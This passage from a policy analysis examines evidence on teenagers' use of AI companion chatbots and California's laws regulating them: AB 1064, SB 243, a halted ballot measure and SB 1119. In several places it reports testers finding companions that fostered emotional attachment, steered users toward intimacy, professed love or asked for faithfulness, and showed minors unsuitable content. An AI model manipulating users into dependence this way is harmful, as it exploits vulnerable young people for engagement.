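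Common Sense Media has not always kept these distinctions. Its November 2025 assessment says that three in four teenagers "use AI for companionship", including emotional support. The survey found only that 72% had tried a companion and that 33% used one for social interaction and relationships. The institute's website also gives the 37% as a share of all tweens and teens. The accurate figures are serious enough without exaggeration, because 12% of Americans aged 13 to 17 is about 2.5 million people.

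### Signs of dependence, harm and benefit

Most teenagers who have tried companions don't seem dependent on them. In the 2025 survey, 80% of users spent more time with friends than with companions, and 6% spent more time with companions. That 6% is only about 45 respondents, but they are the teenagers most likely to be replacing people with chatbots. At some point, 33% of users had taken an important matter to a companion instead of a person.

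SSRS's *The Common Sense Media Census* (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, whom the polling firm invited through parents on its panel. Among children who use AI, 20% said a month without it would be hard, rising to 42% of daily users. This is weak evidence of emotional dependence, because the survey's definition of AI includes search summaries and writing assistants, and many of these children may have been thinking of homework. More relevantly, a quarter of the children who had discussed their feelings with AI said it sometimes understood them better than most people do.

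The survey also found that 54% of daily AI users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of children who used AI less than once a month or not at all. Common Sense Media says that lonely children may be seeking support from AI, or that relying on AI may be displacing healthier ways of coping. The survey doesn't establish which explanation is right. Odgers raised the same problem about girls and social media.

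Estimates of harm depend on what surveys ask. In 2026, 17% of young chatbot users said a chatbot had shown or told them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age. Only a third of them had told a trusted adult, which suggests parents miss most such incidents. In the 2025 survey, 34% of companion users had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did. Hinduja and Patchin's figure of nearly half is higher partly because they also counted misinformation. None of these percentages shows how severe the experiences were.

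Some teenagers also report benefits. In the 2025 survey, 39% of companion users said they had practised social skills with a companion and then used them in real life, most often to start conversations. These are self-reports, and nobody checked whether the teenagers' skills had improved. The reports of discomfort have the same limitation, so it would be inconsistent to accept one set and dismiss the other.

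### Experiments on loneliness and dependence

In a four-week trial published in March 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. They also randomly assigned each participant to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

Campaigners quote the trial's finding that participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, socialised less with real people and showed more emotional dependence. But participants chose how long to spend rather than being randomly assigned an amount of time, so lonelier people may have talked to it more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT leaves people lonelier than not using it.

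The randomised comparisons are more reliable, and they only partly fit Steyer's explanation. People assigned to personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who talked about anything they liked, but they tended to be less emotionally dependent. If intimate conversation were the main cause of dependence, they should have been more dependent. Voice at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. However, the comparisons used ChatGPT, which is not built to profess love, and a companion that asks a user to stay faithful might have quite different effects.

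In its Character.AI assessment, Common Sense Media quotes the finding about heavy users and adds in brackets that they were using ChatGPT "as a social AI companion". This is misleading because the researchers had assigned about a third of participants to impersonal topics.

The same assessment criticises two studies that found benefits. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, researchers at Harvard Business School found that talking to a companion reduced adults' loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and more than watching videos. Loneliness also fell among users they followed for a week. Common Sense Media objects that a week is too short, that the biggest drop came on the first day, and that loneliness followed a similar pattern in the control group. The last objection is the strongest, because it suggests that much of the decline over the week would have happened without the companion.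 The short comparison with other activities is still reasonable evidence of relief on the day.

The second study surveyed 1,006 students who had used Replika for more than a month. Thirty of them said, without being asked directly, that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. Such reports deserve attention, but people who disliked the app had probably left within the month, and the study had no comparison group. The researchers collected their data in 2021, and Common Sense Media found that a later version steered users towards intimacy almost immediately.

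All of these participants were adults. There seems to be no published trial that randomly assigned minors to use or avoid an AI companion, and no study that has followed young companion users for years. Common Sense Media called for more research on long-term effects when it published its companion tests.

The tests, surveys and experiments found that some chatbots encouraged attachment, a minority of teenagers use them for emotional support, and heavy users are lonelier on average. The evidence is mixed on how much this matters. Testers found behaviour alarming enough to rule the products out for all minors, but most teenagers who use companions spend more time with their friends than with the chatbots, and short experiments on adults found some relief from loneliness. These results are compatible if the harm falls mainly on a small group of vulnerable or heavy users, which is plausible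 but unproven.

Researchers could study minors without assigning any child to a companion. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens gradually, so for a time only some teenagers had the new protections. If the order in which teenagers got them was close to random, the company could compare the two groups' hours of use, late-night conversations and signs of distress, and it already holds most of that data. The comparison would show whether making a chatbot less like a friend reduces dependence.

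## The age limits Steyer sought, the laws that passed and the objections

Steyer's demand that nobody under 18 use AI companions was first seriously tested in California, where Common Sense Media sponsored a bill in 2025. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, quotes him saying that a law passed there "becomes the law of the United States". California has since passed two laws on companion chatbots, and neither contains the age limit he wanted.

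### The LEAD for Kids Act and its veto

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote the bill, AB 1064, also called the LEAD for Kids Act. It did not ban companions for minors outright. A company could offer one to a child only if the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behaviours. The California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) lists them:

- encouraging self-harm, violence, drug or alcohol use, disordered eating or illegal activity;
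- offering therapy without a licensed professional's supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help;
- erotic or sexually explicit interactions;
- putting validation of the child's beliefs or wishes ahead of accuracy or safety;
- putting engagement ahead of any of these safeguards.

The bill covered any chatbot that remembers a user's details, asks about feelings unprompted and keeps up a conversation about personal matters. That would include some versions of ChatGPT, which fits the broader position Steyer took in August 2025.

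A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued that nobody can guarantee a large language model will never flatter a child or encourage an eating disorder, so a cautious company would probably have shut minors out altogether. It pointed out that weight-loss tips are harmless to most users but could count as encouragement to someone with an undisclosed eating disorder. Steyer would presumably have welcomed the exclusion of minors from Character.AI, but minors would also have lost access to useful homework assistants.

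Both chambers passed the bill by wide margins, 31–6 in the Senate and 60–8 in the Assembly. OpenAI's lobbyists opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, as did several trade groups. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed the bill's failure on a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". The filings that Lima-Strong reviewed show that four industry groups spent just under $500,000 on all their California lobbying in the first half of 2025, while Common Sense Media spent more than $94,000. Those filings don't establish the multimillion-dollar figure, but it may be right, because spending probably peaked later and other companies also lobbied.

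Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025. He called the behaviour it targeted "abhorrent" but said such broad restrictions might unintentionally amount to a total ban for minors, who need to learn how to use AI safely. He promised to work on another bill the following year. Steyer said Newsom had been under "tremendous pressure from the Big Tech Lobby". That may be true, but Newsom's stated objection was based on a fair reading of the bill.

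Newsom instead signed SB 243, a narrower bill by Senator Steve Padilla. It requires companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must tell them they are talking to AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and sexual suggestions. Families can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Common Sense Media had withdrawn its support shortly before the final vote, after legislators weakened the bill by removing a requirement for outside audits, among other changes.

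### Steyer's deal with OpenAI

A week after the veto, Common Sense Media filed a ballot initiative, the California Kids AI Safety Act. It reused much of AB 1064's language, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. In December, OpenAI filed a rival initiative that mirrored SB 243, as Redwood City Pulse's *OpenAI, children's advocates join forces on initiative to protect kids from chatbots* (2026) reports.

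OpenAI's version would have added little for children, since SB 243 was about to take effect. It would mainly have made that law hard to strengthen, because later changes would have needed a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Senator Steve Padilla called the proposal "cynically designed to hijack my legislation" in his office's *Senator Padilla Condemns OpenAI Effort to Stifle Chatbot Protections and Announces Legislation*.

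On 9 January 2026 the two sides merged their initiatives into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, and OpenAI committed $10 million to the campaign. CalMatters (2026) reports that Steyer gave up his proposed bans on student smartphones in schools and on minors using chatbots capable of erotic or sexually explicit talk. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* reports that the merged version also dropped families' right to sue and left enforcement to the attorney general.

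The merged measure dropped the ban on chatbots capable of erotic talk. This was the biggest retreat from Steyer's original demand, because the ban would have kept minors off some products entirely. Under the merged measure, they could use a chatbot as long as the company took reasonable steps to control what the chatbot told them. Common Sense Media still repeated in its announcement that AI companions "are not safe for anyone under 18".

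The measure was weaker than AB 1064 in some respects, but it added annual risk assessments, independent audits, parental controls and limits on advertising to children. OpenAI's Chris Lehane described what the company gained, telling KQED that Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that such trust was important for the "societal license to be able to operate".

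Two groups that had sponsored earlier AI laws, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California, wrote to lawmakers in February. In the letter, published by Common Cause (2026), they warned that the measure would exempt AI companies from existing state consumer protections. They also objected that it defined harm to children as "severe harms", which left out mental or emotional distress, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. The second objection is strong because emotional dependence is central to Steyer's own case against companions.

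CITED's John Bennett also complained that Steyer had negotiated alone with OpenAI and left out the advocates who had been working with Bauer-Kahan. He found the tactics puzzling, because campaigners usually start with a very strong proposal and then bargain it down in the legislature. He warned that lawmakers would need a two-thirds vote to fix the measure if new dangers appeared.

Steyer answered that he would use whatever strategy, or combination of strategies, got protections enacted. He told Axios that "in an ideal world" the legislature would quickly pass something similar and save everyone the cost of a campaign. This is a reasonable defence of the ballot route, because Newsom had just vetoed a bill that passed with large majorities and a governor can't veto a ballot measure. It does not explain why the measure needed a narrow definition of harm. Common Sense Media responded to the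 letter by calling the measure the strongest in the country, but did not directly address the criticisms.

### From the ballot measure to SB 1119

Opposition to the measure grew. In March, a wider coalition published an open letter against OpenAI "writing its own regulations". Even Children Now, Steyer's earlier group, said the initiative had "numerous loopholes". Common Sense Media and OpenAI halted the campaign, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

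By then, legislators were working on SB 1119 and a parallel Assembly bill, and the committee describes both as building on the initiative's framework. The initiative therefore seems to have helped Steyer as a first draft, and perhaps as a threat. But Newsom had already promised a new bill, so it is hard to know how much the threat mattered.

The Senate voted 39–0 for SB 1119 and the Assembly voted 64–4 for it, according to *A Victory for Children* from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. Legislators named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Common Sense Media supported the bill, and OpenAI also backed it shortly before it passed. Most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027.

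The table compares the law with the merged measure and with AB 1064, the bill that came closest to making Steyer's original demand law. The details of SB 1119 come from its text in CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026). Some details of the merged measure come from the petition summary in Ballotpedia's *California AI Companion Chatbot Regulations Initiative (2026)*.

| Provision | AB 1064 (vetoed) | Merged measure (halted) | SB 1119 (enacted) |
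|---|---|---|---|
| Access | No companion for minors unless it is "not foreseeably capable" of listed harms | Minors may use chatbots, with protections | Minors may use chatbots, with protections; parents can block under-16s |
| Emotional manipulation | A chatbot capable of excessive validation is off limits to minors | Reasonable steps against emotional dependence, simulated romance and posing as human | Reasonable measures against romance, claims to have feelings, excessive flattery and encouraging reliance for emotional support |
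| Age assurance | From 2027, treat users as children unless the company reasonably determines otherwise | Technology that estimates age | Mainly an age signal from the device or app store; or child protections for everyone |
| Parental alerts | None | Available if a child expresses intent to self-harm | For an imminent threat, either an alert to a linked parent or direct access to a helpline |
| Audits | None | Every year | Every two years, the first by 2029 for existing chatbots |
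| Right to sue | Yes | No | Yes, for actual harm |

SB 1119 also sets defaults that only a parent can change. They turn off push notifications and limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day. The chatbot's memory of earlier conversations is off too, though companies with effective safeguards can provide it to users aged 16 and over.

The list of forbidden behaviour is close to Steyer's description of how companions create attachment. It includes discouraging breaks, claiming a special understanding of the child and asking for gifts to keep the relationship going. But it does not ban chatbots from acting as friends. The teachers' union CFT had asked for a clear ban on simulating friendship or affection, and other groups wanted the bill to follow one passed in New York that built on AB 1064. The lack of such a ban may be an important gap, because friendly behaviour was also what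 OpenAI restricted least reliably when it launched ChatGPT for Teens.

These rules govern what software may tell a child, so they are more open to a free-speech challenge than audits or time limits. The committee's staff believed that the state can restrict AI output, but acknowledged that courts are only beginning to address the question.

The parental alert requirement is weaker than Padilla's office suggests. The office's summary mentions notifying a parent when there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm, but the law lets a company give the child a quick way to reach a crisis helpline instead. The company has a firmer duty to tell a parent, where practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed in connection with the conversations. The law named after Adam Raine would therefore not necessarily have required OpenAI to warn his parents before he died.

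Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue don't need an audit until 2032. This exemption addresses start-ups' complaints about cost, but it probably also covers the smaller companion apps that first led Steyer to call for an age limit, including Character.AI.

Families can sue only for actual harm, and a claim for emotional harm must involve serious distress. A June draft would also have allowed punitive damages, which can far exceed a family's losses. On 28 August, three days before the Assembly vote, legislators narrowed the circumstances in which families could sue, according to a Politico report summarised in Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids’ AI Chatbot Safety*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly tried to reach Newsom around that time. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two spoke directly, and there is no public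 evidence that Altman caused the change.

Even so, SB 1119 addresses most of the objections to Steyer's deal. It restores families' right to sue, leaves other state laws in force and went through public hearings. Lawmakers can amend it like an ordinary statute. It only partly addresses the complaint about "severe harms", because its definition of harm now includes psychological and emotional harm, but only if it is severe. Prosecutors can seek penalties of up to $15,000 per affected child for intentional violations. A company whose chatbot professes love to a 14-year-old could face these penalties without proof that the child suffered.

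### Objections to bans and age checks

Other critics think Steyer's original demand went too far. Ambrose, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argues that a ban would take away support that some teenagers find useful, and that enforcing it would require verifying everyone's age, including adults'.

The evidence for such benefits is thin, but a ban would apply equally to a teenager who uses a companion to practise starting conversations and to one who has stopped seeing friends. Steyer would reply that the companies bear the burden of proof. That position is coherent, but it leaves unclear what evidence could satisfy him while minors can't use the products.

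The objection to age verification is strong against any law that requires identity documents. SB 1119 mostly avoids it by relying on a separate California law that takes effect in 2027. A parent setting up a child's phone or computer can enter the child's age, and the device then sends apps only the user's age bracket, so adults don't have to show a chatbot company their identity documents. The signal can be wrong because it relies on the age someone entered. For example, a child who uses a parent's laptop may look like an adult.

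Hinduja's objections concern the federal GUARD Act, which is closer to what Steyer first asked for. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in October 2025. It would require companies to verify users' ages and bar them from offering AI companions to minors. Hinduja argues that its definition of a companion is broad enough to cover ordinary assistants, and that teenagers barred from mainstream products would move to services with no safeguards.

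SB 1119 also uses a broad definition, taken from SB 243, that covers general-purpose chatbots. The breadth matters less in a law that lets minors use chatbots, because a homework assistant can follow a rule against professing love and still help with algebra. It matters more for the time limits, which TechNet, an industry group, said make little sense for a 17-year-old using an assistant for schoolwork. SB 1119 does not address this objection, and a student whose account isn't linked to a parent's has no way to exceed two hours a day.

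Hinduja's prediction about unguarded services is harder to assess. The one real trial is Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors, announced in October 2025, about two weeks after Newsom vetoed AB 1064. There seems to be no published study of what its teenage users did next. The planned sale excludes under-18s' accounts, so the company evidently still had some a year later, but this doesn't show whether anyone was using them. Probably some teenagers moved to other apps, some lied about their age and some stopped, and the argument for or against a ban depends heavily on how many did each. Researchers could still ask former users, and it would be worth doing so before another legislature considers a ban.

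SB 1119 reduces this risk by letting companies serve minors, but doesn't remove it. A company that excludes children escapes most of the law's duties, though it must still establish users' ages and explain publicly how it does so. Large companies such as OpenAI will probably accept the duties, but a small companion app may exclude teenagers rather than comply. The law would then achieve part of what Steyer originally wanted, but it could also cause the displacement Hinduja expects.

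Congress has not enacted the GUARD Act. The House has passed the KIDS Act, a broader package on children's online safety, but it has not become law either. Both bills will lapse if they are not enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.
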